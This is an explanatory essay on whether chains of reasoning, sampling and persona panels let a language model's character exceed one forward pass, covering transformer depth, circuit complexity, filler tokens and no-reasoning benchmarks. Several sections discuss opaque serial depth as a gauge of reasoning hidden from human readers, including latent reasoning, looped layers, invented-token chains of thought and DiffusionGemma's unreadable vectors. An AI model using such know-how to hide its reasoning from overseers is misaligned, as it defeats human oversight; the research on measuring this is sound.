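# Can chains of reasoning and panels of personas take a character beyond one pass of its language model?

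## What a forward pass is, and what a character is

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A forward pass is one run through all the network's layers, and every pass uses the same layers whether the question is trivial or hard. Since about 2022, developers have therefore gotten better answers by using many passes on one problem. The model may write out its reasoning before it answers, or produce dozens of answers from which a program picks one. It may also write the parts of several experts who argue, or work for hours with a search engine and a code interpreter.

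The resulting text usually portrays a speaker, such as an assistant or a law professor. This speaker, the character, can reach answers that no single pass of the network could have given. Whether that takes the character beyond its model depends on what a pass does and what kind of thing a character is.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A small program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, by convention described as running from bottom to top. Scott Alexander's essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026) puts current frontier models at around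 100 layers, but this is a guess because the leading companies do not publish the figure.

Each layer performs two operations. In the first, attention, the layer compares the vector at each position with the vectors at earlier positions and mixes in information from those that match best. In the second, it transforms each position's vector separately. Write h(t, ℓ) for the vector at position t after layer ℓ, so that h(t, 0) is the vector of the token itself. Then

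h(t, ℓ) = F_ℓ( h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1) ),

where F_ℓ stands for the arithmetic of layer ℓ, whose constants (the weights) training has fixed. After the top layer, L, the network turns the last position's vector into a score z_i for every entry i in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The number T is the temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

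The forward pass ends with these probabilities. A few lines of ordinary code then draw one token at random according to them, append it to the text and run the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the code draws a token that marks the end, and the resulting text is called a rollout. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) treat a rollout as a single large circuit built from copies of one network. Each copy takes in the prompt and the tokens that all the earlier copies produced.

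Even a short answer usually takes more than one pass. If the tokenizer splits "1764" into two tokens, the network runs twice, and the second run can use the first token. Strictly, only a one-token answer comes from a single pass. Experiments that forbid written reasoning still tend to allow a few passes, so "one pass" is a limiting case. A long prompt does not add passes, because the network processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. This makes the computation wider but does not add layers.

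### What later passes can read

A new pass builds on the work done at earlier positions. The formula for h(t, ℓ) contains the vectors of all those positions, and in practice the computer caches the parts of them that attention needs. But each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, at its own position and at earlier ones. Suppose the network works out something useful at position 10, layer 30. At position 11, layers 31 and above can use that result, but layer 5 cannot.

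No other layer in the same pass can use a result that first appears in the top layer. The result can return to the bottom of the stack only through the token that the loop draws. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) entries carries at most 17 bits, while the vector that produced it holds thousands of numbers.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a man called Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice suited to a river bank. When then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it said this was highly likely. The paper explains this with an experiment by Lepori and colleagues on a smaller Google model, Gemma 2 9B. In the lower layers, the vector for "bank" remained a mixture of both meanings. The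 river meaning became dominant only in the deep layers, where the lower layers at later tokens could not access it.

The mechanism is real, but the Fred example is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Mozer and colleagues report that Gemini sometimes answered correctly and that newer models are much less prone to the error. Gemini's first reply also contained the words "river bank", so the settled meaning was in the text and available to every layer by the time of the second question, but its second reply didn't reflect it. Something similar happened in another of their examples, where a version of Gemini 3 that reasons in writing had to think of a number for a guessing game. It wrote down 42 and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the player guessed 42, it answered "lower" again, although the 42 was still in its input. Writing a result down makes it available to the bottom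 layers, but later passes may not use it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure how much a model can do between one written token and the next by its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of elementary operations that must run one after another without passing through anything a person can read. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length, that comes to 11,662 steps. The bound grows with the logarithm of T because attention sums over all the tokens, and adding T numbers in pairs takes only log₂ T rounds. Making the text a thousand times longer therefore adds about 200 steps.

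Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) conclude in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that if a model reasons in ordinary text, the opaque depth of an entire rollout equals that of one pass at full length. This holds even when the model summarizes its own context, saves notes or exchanges messages with other agents, as long as all of it is text. The total serial depth, counted through the tokens, does grow. A hundred layers and a thousand tokens, for example, allow a chain of up to 100,000 layer-steps. They also find that the opaque depth of open models has risen only slowly in recent years, and that developers have added depth through written reasoning instead.

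Some recent models also lengthen the pass by running certain layers more than once. In Alexander's example, a four-layer network that runs its second and third layers three times does as much computation as eight layers. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (Sina, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that the developer Zhipu runs 28 layers of its GLM-5.4 twice. It also says that in Zhipu's earlier trials on a smaller model, looping improved results in mathematics and science while the written reasoning became shorter.

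A loop adds computation before each token, much as extra layers would, and the model can still write out its intermediate steps. Kahn therefore overstates the case in writing that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Looping also keeps the upward flow. As Mozer and colleagues point out, a state that changes with every new token still moves up through the layers until none are left, and looping only increases the effective number of layers.

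The real exceptions are designs for latent reasoning such as Meta's COCONUT, which feeds the top layer's vector straight back into the bottom layer without turning it into a token. A later step can then use a result that was never written out, and the opaque depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of such steps.

### Simulator and simulacra

The network is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token, whether the text is a recipe, a quarrel between sisters or a brief to a court. Speakers appear in the rollouts, but the network as described here is not itself a speaker. Since 2022, many researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, have called the network a simulator and the things its rollouts portray simulacra.

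The network is usually compared to physical law, and its characters to people governed by that law. Physical law governs everything a student does in an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student rather than to physical law. Similarly, when a network writes a story in which a chess master teaches a beginner, it produces both players' moves, but the beginner may play badly while the master does not. A test of one character therefore does not measure what every character from the same network could do.

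The cache is computed from the tokens, so erasing it and running the network over the same text again gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding. With fixed weights, the text so far therefore determines everything that an ordinary transformer carries from one pass to the next. Two personas on the same network, say a sceptical statistician and an optimistic engineer, differ in the text that precedes their turns and in the random sampling of their own words. They have no separate memories or separately trained skills.

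The vocabulary suited models like GPT-3, which were trained only to predict the next token in existing text. Companies now also train the network on examples of good replies and on human ratings. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces complete rollouts, a program or a person scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable. One character, the helpful assistant, then appears by default, though the same network can still write the lines of a villain or a committee. On this reading, "Claude" or "ChatGPT", as the name of someone a user talks to, refers to a character that the weights have made very probable.

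The distinction between model and character fits current assistants less well than it fit GPT-3. Prediction training scores each token against what a human wrote. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, such as a correct proof, that the model reaches while writing as the assistant. Part of the assistant's skill and much of its manner are therefore now in the weights, which no longer simply predict human text. The structural part of the distinction still holds because it depends on the generation loop, not on the training. The weights stay fixed while the text grows, and the character exists in the growing text.

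### Four ways to spend more passes

Methods that use many passes on a problem differ in which tokens each pass takes as input. In a longer chain of thought, each pass takes in all the earlier tokens, so serial depth grows with the length of the text. With more samples, the model generates several rollouts independently, and a program then compares their answers. In a model with 100 layers, ten samples of 100 tokens each use the same 1,000 passes as one chain of 1,000 tokens, but their longest path is 10,000 layer-steps, compared with 100,000 for the chain.

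A program that sets up more personas gives each rollout its own role and often passes one rollout's text to the others, which combines separate attempts with some serial depth. To take more actions, the model writes a command, another program runs it, and the result enters the text. Taking actions differs in kind from the other three methods because the result can contain facts that are in neither the weights nor the prompt, or a calculation that the network never performed.

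All of these methods raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The empirical and mathematical question is whether the extra passes solve more problems, and if so, which ones and why. The conceptual question is who any such gain belongs to.

Suppose a network solves 20 problems out of 100 when it must answer immediately, and 70 when it can write before answering. Whether the assistant that solved the extra 50 has exceeded its model depends on what "the model" means, which experiments cannot settle. If it means a single pass, the assistant has exceeded it. If it means the weights together with everything that running them in a loop can produce, no character could ever exceed it. Experiments can test whether the figures hold up and whether the same number of passes would have worked better in another arrangement. Choosing a definition does not help predict whether ten personas will outperform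 one.

Tools make it harder to avoid choosing a definition, because someone has to decide where the system ends. Sheffield and colleagues count a swarm of communicating agents as one AI system for their measurements, and exclude the computers and people that the agents call on for help.

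## What one forward pass cannot compute

A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations before it produces a token. Complexity theorists have studied devices with this limit since the 1980s, and researchers have more recently applied their results to transformers. If certain widely believed conjectures hold, there are problems that no choice of weights can solve in one pass once the input is long enough. The same theory gives the number of written steps that would be enough to solve them.

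### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which turns its input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If gates run in parallel, size measures the amount of hardware and depth measures the time.

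A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Theorists sort problems by how the circuits' size and depth must grow with n. In all the circuit classes below, size grows no faster than some power of n.

| Class | What it allows | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth; AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
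| TC0 | AC0 plus MAJORITY gates, which give 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Counting the 1s in a string |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; two inputs per gate | Evaluating a formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs |
| P | Any computation whose number of steps is at most some power of n | Evaluating any given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. AC0 is known to be smaller than TC0 because no AC0 family can decide parity, whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even than P, although nearly all complexity theorists believe both.

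As Merrill and Sabharwal recount in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), their earlier work showed that transformers that answer immediately are in TC0. Each layer multiplies numbers, adds them up over the input's n positions and divides. TC0 circuits can do this at a depth that does not depend on n. A stack of L layers therefore becomes a stack of L such circuits, and L does not change with input length. The proof holds even if the vectors get wider as n grows, but it assumes that each number has only about log n bits, just enough to give every position its own index.

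Real hardware stores each number in 16 or 32 bits, whatever the length of the text, and rounds after every addition, whereas the earlier proofs add everything exactly and round once at the end. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) redid the analysis with rounding at each step. With a constant number of bits, a fixed-depth transformer can compute only functions in AC0, so it cannot even decide parity on long enough inputs. With log n bits and fixed-point numbers, the TC0 bound still holds. The paper leaves open the case of floating-point numbers with log n bits, which is closest to the earlier proofs.

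They illustrate the difference with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Its 16-bit format has no number between 256 and 258, so they conclude that the model cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens.

### Five cups and a long list of shuffles

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A list of shuffles follows, and the question is how the cups stand at the end. Take three shuffles:

1. Swap the first two cups: A B C D E becomes B A C D E.
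2. Move the last cup to the front: B A C D E becomes E B A C D.
3. Swap the second and fourth cups: E B A C D becomes E C A B D.

The order of the shuffles matters. Doing the second one first and then the other two gives A C B E D. A solver therefore can't just count how often each kind of shuffle occurs, as it could when adding up a column of numbers.

Applying n shuffles one at a time takes n steps, but combining them in pairs is faster. Two successive shuffles amount to one combined shuffle, which someone can work out without knowing where the cups are. A team could combine shuffles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time, then pair up the results and repeat. Each round halves the list, so a thousand shuffles take ten rounds. This puts the problem in NC1. Whether it is also in TC0 depends on whether some method needs only a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is.

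A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 makes this very unlikely. He showed that a list of five-cup shuffles can imitate any NC1 computation. For example, with suitable shuffles a and b, the list "do a if x is 1, do b if y is 1, undo a if x is 1, undo b if y is 1" computes x AND y for two bits x and y. If either bit is 0, everything cancels and the cups end where they began. If both are 1, the cups end up moved, because the order of a and b matters.

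With five cups, one can choose a and b so that the leftover movement is, like them, a cycle through all five positions. It can then serve as the a or b of a larger list, and this nesting can continue to any depth. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a formula of depth log₂ n needs only about n² shuffles. With four cups, three levels of nesting cancel out all movement, and shallow transformers can solve the four-cup problem.

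If a TC0 circuit could solve every list of five-cup shuffles, it could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. If the classes differ, as almost everyone expects, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through lists of every length in one pass. This holds for any weights, so it also holds for any character that answers in one pass.

### What written steps buy

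Tracking the cups becomes easy if the model can write down intermediate steps. It writes the arrangement after the first shuffle, reads it back, applies the second shuffle and writes the new arrangement. Each step is a small lookup, and each written token is fed back in at the model's first layer.

Li and colleagues prove that T written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute. For example, if a circuit negates its first input and then ANDs the result with the second input, its chain of thought is two tokens long, one for the value of each gate. For each position in the text, the network stores which kind of gate comes next and which two earlier values feed it. Attention fetches the two values, the second half of the layer applies the gate, and the generation loop writes the result as the next token. The circuit can be any depth because each pass computes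 only one gate.

In this construction the circuit is built into the network's position codes, and there may be a different network for every input length. It proves that suitable weights exist for each length, which is less than one model that handles them all. Merrill and Sabharwal prove their results for a single network. Its written tokens imitate the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If CoT(t) is the set of problems that a transformer can solve with t written steps, then

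TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n),

where TIME(t) stands for what a Turing machine can do in about t steps and SPACE(s) for what it can do with about s cells of memory. They also show that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps.

How much the writing helps depends on how its length grows with that of the input:

- With about log n steps, the transformer stays within log-space, the problems that a machine can solve with only enough memory to keep a few pointers into its input. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where this many steps would help.
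- With about n steps, it can recognise every regular language. These are the patterns that a device with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading, and the cups are an example, with 120 arrangements as the states.
- With a number of steps up to any fixed power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

Li and colleagues explain why a logarithmic number of steps adds so little. If the model writes log₂ n binary tokens, there are only n possible chains. A circuit can check them all in parallel, keep the one whose tokens all match what the network would have written, and read off its answer. This takes more gates but hardly any more depth.

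A similar argument applies to a panel. Suppose that a thousand personas each answer in one pass and a program takes the majority. Together they form a thousand fixed-depth circuits side by side, with one MAJORITY gate on top. The vote may well correct random errors, but the panel is still a fixed-depth circuit, so it is no more able to solve the five-cup problem than one persona is.

The results about what written steps can do need more assumptions than the results about the limits of a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal use idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches and gives none to the rest. In their main construction, each position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself. They also need a slightly generalised version of the step that rescales vectors between layers. They add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably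 impractical.

Adding layers can replace written reasoning on some problems, and it takes fewer sequential steps. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) studies questions that break down into a tree of smaller ones. For example, to find which US state's highest mountain is the lowest, one must first find the highest point of every state, which can happen in parallel, and then compare them. Transformers of fixed depth cannot solve all such questions if TC0 and NC1 differ. A transformer with one layer for each level of the tree can, because a layer can answer all the sub-questions on one level together. A shallow transformer can also solve them by writing about as many tokens as the tree has nodes, but it has to produce them one at a time. For a balanced tree with a million nodes, that takes about a million passes in a row, while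 the deeper network needs one pass through about twenty layers.

### Small transformers trained on serial problems

Li and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers with different numbers of layers. They trained each network from scratch for up to a million steps, always on fresh examples. Some networks learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write out intermediate results first.

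A network that learns from written steps also gets more information about the task, and this, rather than depth, could explain its advantage. The researchers therefore trained another group of networks with hints. These networks had to predict the same intermediate results at successive positions of the input but could not read their predictions back, so they received the extra information without the extra serial computation.

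Without written steps, accuracy on the five-element shuffles mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one position out of five, even with hints. Networks that wrote out the arrangement after each shuffle did well. The control task was addition modulo 7, which needs no long chain. On that task, shallow networks with hints did well on inputs of moderate length, though written steps still helped on longer ones.

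Another task was repeated squaring, in which the network starts with a number r, squares it n times, and keeps only the remainder after division by a prime p. With r = 3 and p = 7, the results run 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on. A single layer solved the task perfectly with written steps, but without them the networks had great difficulty. Cryptographers rely on the belief that repeated squaring has no parallel shortcut, but they use enormous moduli with special properties. Li and colleagues used primes below 1,000 and acknowledge that these do not quite meet the conditions. With moduli that small, the results soon repeat in a cycle, as they do for 7, so a shallow network with a large enough table could in principle count the squarings and look up the answer. The failure without written steps is therefore evidence more about what training finds than about what one pass can compute.

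The last task, evaluating a randomly generated circuit, is among the hardest in P. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve it in general, TC0 would contain all of P. Writing out the steps again greatly improved performance, especially in shallow networks.

The scoring was strict, since a network with written steps got credit only if it predicted every token of the chain correctly. But the researchers trained a separate network for each input length, so the experiments do not test whether a network that has learned to track twenty shuffles can also track two hundred, as users would want a general assistant to do.

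### Putting a number on depth

The theorems apply equally to networks of 20 and 200 layers, because both numbers are fixed. The two networks differ in opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is intractable, so they measure the depth of the circuit formed by the network's own arithmetic, which gives an upper bound.

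Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first layer has a depth of 2, from one multiplication and one activation (a simple function applied to each unit's result). In the second layer, each unit multiplies each of four values by a weight, adds the results in pairs over two rounds and applies the activation, for a depth of 4. The output adds 3, from one multiplication and two rounds of addition, bringing the total to 9. By the same method, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, has a depth bound of 4,490 at full text length, compared with 11,662 for the 27B version.

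These totals depend heavily on what counts as one operation. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, count any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single gate, so a multiplication and the addition after it can merge. They get a depth of 73 or 79 for each layer of the smallest Gemma 3, depending on the layer's type. Its 26 layers total 1,922, less than half of the 4,490. A depth figure is useful mainly for comparing models under the same rules, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's. By the Redwood count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000.

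### Serial reasoning without words

The theorems don't require the intermediate steps to be in a human language. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the chain of thought is a string of ones and zeros. Any design that carries a result from a late layer back to an early one adds serial depth, though some designs add more than others.

A recurrent network passes a vector from each token to the next within the same layer. A path through it can go up a layer or along to the next token, but never down, so the longest path grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. In a design like COCONUT, it grows with the number of layers times the number of tokens, because the path can climb through all the layers at every step. Some designs that look recurrent, such as Mamba, gain much less. Mamba usually carries a hidden state from token to token, but a parallel calculation gives the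 same result with only logarithmic extra depth. If a model stores vectors in a lasting memory, reads them later and writes new ones, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can give no bound on the longest path in terms of layers and tokens.

Which of these steps count as opaque depends on what a person can read. Sheffield and colleagues treat an output as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, later training added no new symbols, and nobody altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. This rule excludes "abstract chain of thought", in which a model reasons in newly invented tokens that have no meaning in any human language, even though they offer the same serial depth as English words.

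The opaque depth of DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google DeepMind, depends heavily on this judgement. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and one vector per position, which blends the tokens it considers likely there. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate an opaque depth of at most 608,016 if those vectors are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If the vectors are readable, the figure is 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. The larger figure is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

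To find out which figure is fairer, they kept only the eight most likely tokens in each vector, or only the tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens in 800 conversations. With the 3% threshold, most were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. With the top eight, many made no sense, because late in the process the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are arbitrary.

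This is fairly good evidence that the current DiffusionGemma does little hidden reasoning between revisions. Engels and colleagues warn that this might not hold for a model with a different design or much more reinforcement learning. Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as high-depth because they want a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model, and because they doubt that tools for reading vectors will keep up with larger ones. The two groups disagree about oversight, but on either view DiffusionGemma runs its network up to 48 times in a row on the same block, which gives it up to 48 times the serial computation of a single pass.

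### From the theorems to real models

The limits on a single pass are statements about inputs that grow without end while the network stays the same, but real inputs are finite. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), by the same two researchers who proved the results on written steps, shows what this means for graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. Under the usual conjectures, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it at every size. But a transformer with d layers can solve it for inputs up to size

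n ≤ 2^((d−20)/2).

For 40 layers, that is about a thousand, and for 100 layers about a trillion, far more than any current model can take as input. The paper has a similar result for regular languages, which covers the cups. Going by these theorems alone, a deep model with suitable weights could track five cups in one pass through any list that fits into its input.

The limits should matter sooner for problems that nobody knows how to split up and recombine in pairs, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit. For a chain of ten thousand gates, no known method does much better than evaluating them in order, so a network of a hundred layers would have to handle a hundred gates per layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions when their outcomes are uncertain, is another such problem. The argument for these limits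 still rests on unproved conjectures. Parity is provably outside AC0, yet Li and colleagues trained 16-bit networks that learned it, as addition modulo 2, with high accuracy. They explain that their inputs were too short for the limit to show.

The theorems also concern only perfect solutions, so a model that tracks the cups correctly through most lists but not all does not contradict them. Similarly, a polynomial number of written steps lets a model solve any problem in P only if the model carries out every step correctly.

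Finally, training may not find weights that solve a problem, even if they exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that training leads to a real algorithm for this problem only if the data are right. It also cites experiments in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, and others in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew. A 100-layer model that fails on a graph with fifty points is far from the limit in the formula, so its failure must come from what it learned. For most everyday problems, we therefore have to measure how much a model can do without writing.

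## How written reasoning carries a computation

Suppose that an assistant has to multiply 347 by 86 and writes three lines:

347 × 80 = 27,760

347 × 6 = 2,082

27,760 + 2,082 = 29,842

Before the first line, the text contains only the two factors. A network that answers at once has to compute both partial products and add them within its layers. After the second line, the text also contains 27,760 and 2,082. The passes that write the third line can use both numbers from the first layer on, so they only have to add. The addition still requires looking ahead, because the network writes the leading digits first and carries come from the right. Before it writes "29", it has to work out that 760 and 82 add up to less than a thousand.

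A network with suitable weights could produce 29,842 without writing these lines, because TC0 circuits can multiply. The theorems on fixed depth therefore do not show that the lines are necessary. Researchers test whether a particular network needs them by preventing it from writing them.

### How far models get without writing

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on two kinds of arithmetic with written reasoning turned off. The prompt included ten solved examples showing only the answers. When multiplying two four-digit numbers, GPT-5.2 was right 33.2% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GPT-5.5 98.5%. On expressions with five to seven nested operations, the same models scored 23.2%, 45.8% and 99.8%.

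A model still needs a few passes to write a product of seven or eight digits. The researchers also used the models through outside providers whose settings they could not control, and they warn against treating the scores as a ranking. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 99.3% on multiplication through its provider but 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves.

Scores on different tasks are hard to compare, so some researchers convert them into human time. They estimate how long each question takes a person and fit a curve that relates a model's success rate p to this time t:

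p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the length of question at which it succeeds half the time, and s sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applies this method to models that must answer without a chain of thought (CoT). GPT-5.5 has a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

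GPT-6 Astra did so well that the method could barely estimate its horizon. On 31 sets of questions with one-token answers, its fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, but few of the questions take people that long. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting between 2 and 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got a horizon of 19 minutes. Their guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A reader objected that this assumption, rather than any data, lowers the estimate. The estimate does depend heavily on the imaginary sets, and its median ranges from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours as their number and task lengths change.

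The horizon for 80% success depends much less on the imaginary tasks. It is 60 seconds without them and 90 seconds with them, and both confidence intervals extend up to about five minutes. So Astra answers reliably without written reasoning only on tasks that would take a person a minute or two.

The scores behind these averages also varied widely between tasks. Astra scored 100% on chained lookups of up to ten steps, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. It solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 39%. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKens, which are number puzzles with arithmetic constraints.

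Some of this improvement may come from depth, since OpenAI reportedly loops some of Astra's layers. But training the same architecture further or better can also lengthen a horizon without changing opaque depth as Sheffield and colleagues define it.

### Known facts that the network fails to combine

Questions that join several facts show more clearly what goes wrong inside a pass. An example is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" The network has to find the director and then use his name to look up the year, which makes two hops. For *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of facts like this from Wikidata, a public database, and gave them to open models with reasoning turned off. They first asked for each fact separately and left out any chain containing a fact the model did not know.

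Three of the models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, correctly answered only 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. In another test, the prompt stated the facts, with all names replaced by invented ones so that the models could not rely on memory, and included sixteen similar chains as decoys. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones, but at six hops Kimi scored 29% and the other two were at chance.

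Difficulty also depends on factors other than the number of hops. The same researchers described random networks of 50 to 60 points in the prompt and asked for a point exactly two links from a given one. The three models succeeded only 9% to 40% of the time, although they could almost always name a direct neighbour. To answer correctly, a model has to follow a chain of two links and also check that the point it names is not a direct neighbour.

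The trouble with recalled facts seems to come from the same upward flow that left Fred's "bank" ambiguous in the lower layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which the network found the right intermediate name but its higher layers often didn't use it. To test whether the name had emerged too late, Biran and colleagues copied vectors from late layers into early ones, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. *Back Attention* (2025) builds such a route into the network, so that lower layers can use vectors from higher ones. This improved accuracy on five datasets with four existing models, and a one-layer transformer with the added route matched a two-layer one without it.

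A written chain provides the same route in an unmodified network. Writing that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* also turns a remembered fact into a stated one, and the models in *ImplicitHop* combined stated facts far more reliably.

### Dots in place of reasoning

A chain of thought can help by storing intermediate results where every layer can access them. It also adds positions at which the network computes, so more work happens in parallel. Finally, it changes the context for the next prediction. After two lines of careful arithmetic, for example, a third is more likely.

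Researchers can separate these effects with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler is the same for every question, so it cannot store 2,082 or any other result as text. But it does add positions, which widens the computation, as a longer prompt would, without adding a route back to the bottom layer.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two early chat models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. By late 2025, filler did help some models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Repeating the question also helped the models he tested. This makes sense because a network that attends only to earlier text can use the whole first copy of the question when it processes each word of the second.

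Baherwani and colleagues inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer in their two arithmetic tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of their models.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Nested arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
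| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most on nested arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%. But its interface does not let outsiders insert the start of a reply, and the researchers warn that this may have affected which attempts they could count.

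*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides the best evidence that networks compute at the filler positions. Adding filler after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Filler before the question did not help, as one would expect if the gain comes from work on the question, because those positions cannot attend to it.

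The researchers then looked for intermediate results with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to a vector from a middle layer to show which token that vector makes most likely. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

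The researchers also intervened on the vectors, because a number they can read off a vector may play no part in the answer. They took 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the cached vectors at the dots from one run into the other. The answer that belonged to the copied vectors rose from about 96th to about 11th among the network's candidates, and in 13% of cases it became the network's answer. The vectors at the dots therefore influenced the answer, although copying them was usually not enough to replace it.

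Filler helped with the systems of equations even though they require several values one after another. That chain is short compared with the number of layers, and DeepSeek V3 could apparently fit the steps into one pass more reliably when it had more positions to spread them over. The logit lens showed the values in the same order with dots as without, from lower layers to higher ones. When the model wrote its reasoning out, each value instead appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. Written reasoning therefore links several passes in sequence, while dots only add positions to one pass.

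Filler can also affect answers just by being in the context. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Those positions could then compute nothing about the question, but the improvement in multiplication remained. The effect also depends on the kind of filler and the number of examples in the prompt. Lists of animals or colours made Qwen3.5-397B write long answers instead of short ones, and its accuracy on multiplication fell almost to zero. With Astra, 500 counting tokens raised the competition mathematics score by about 12 percentage points, but ten counting tokens lowered the score on a numerical test of strategic reasoning by 14 points.

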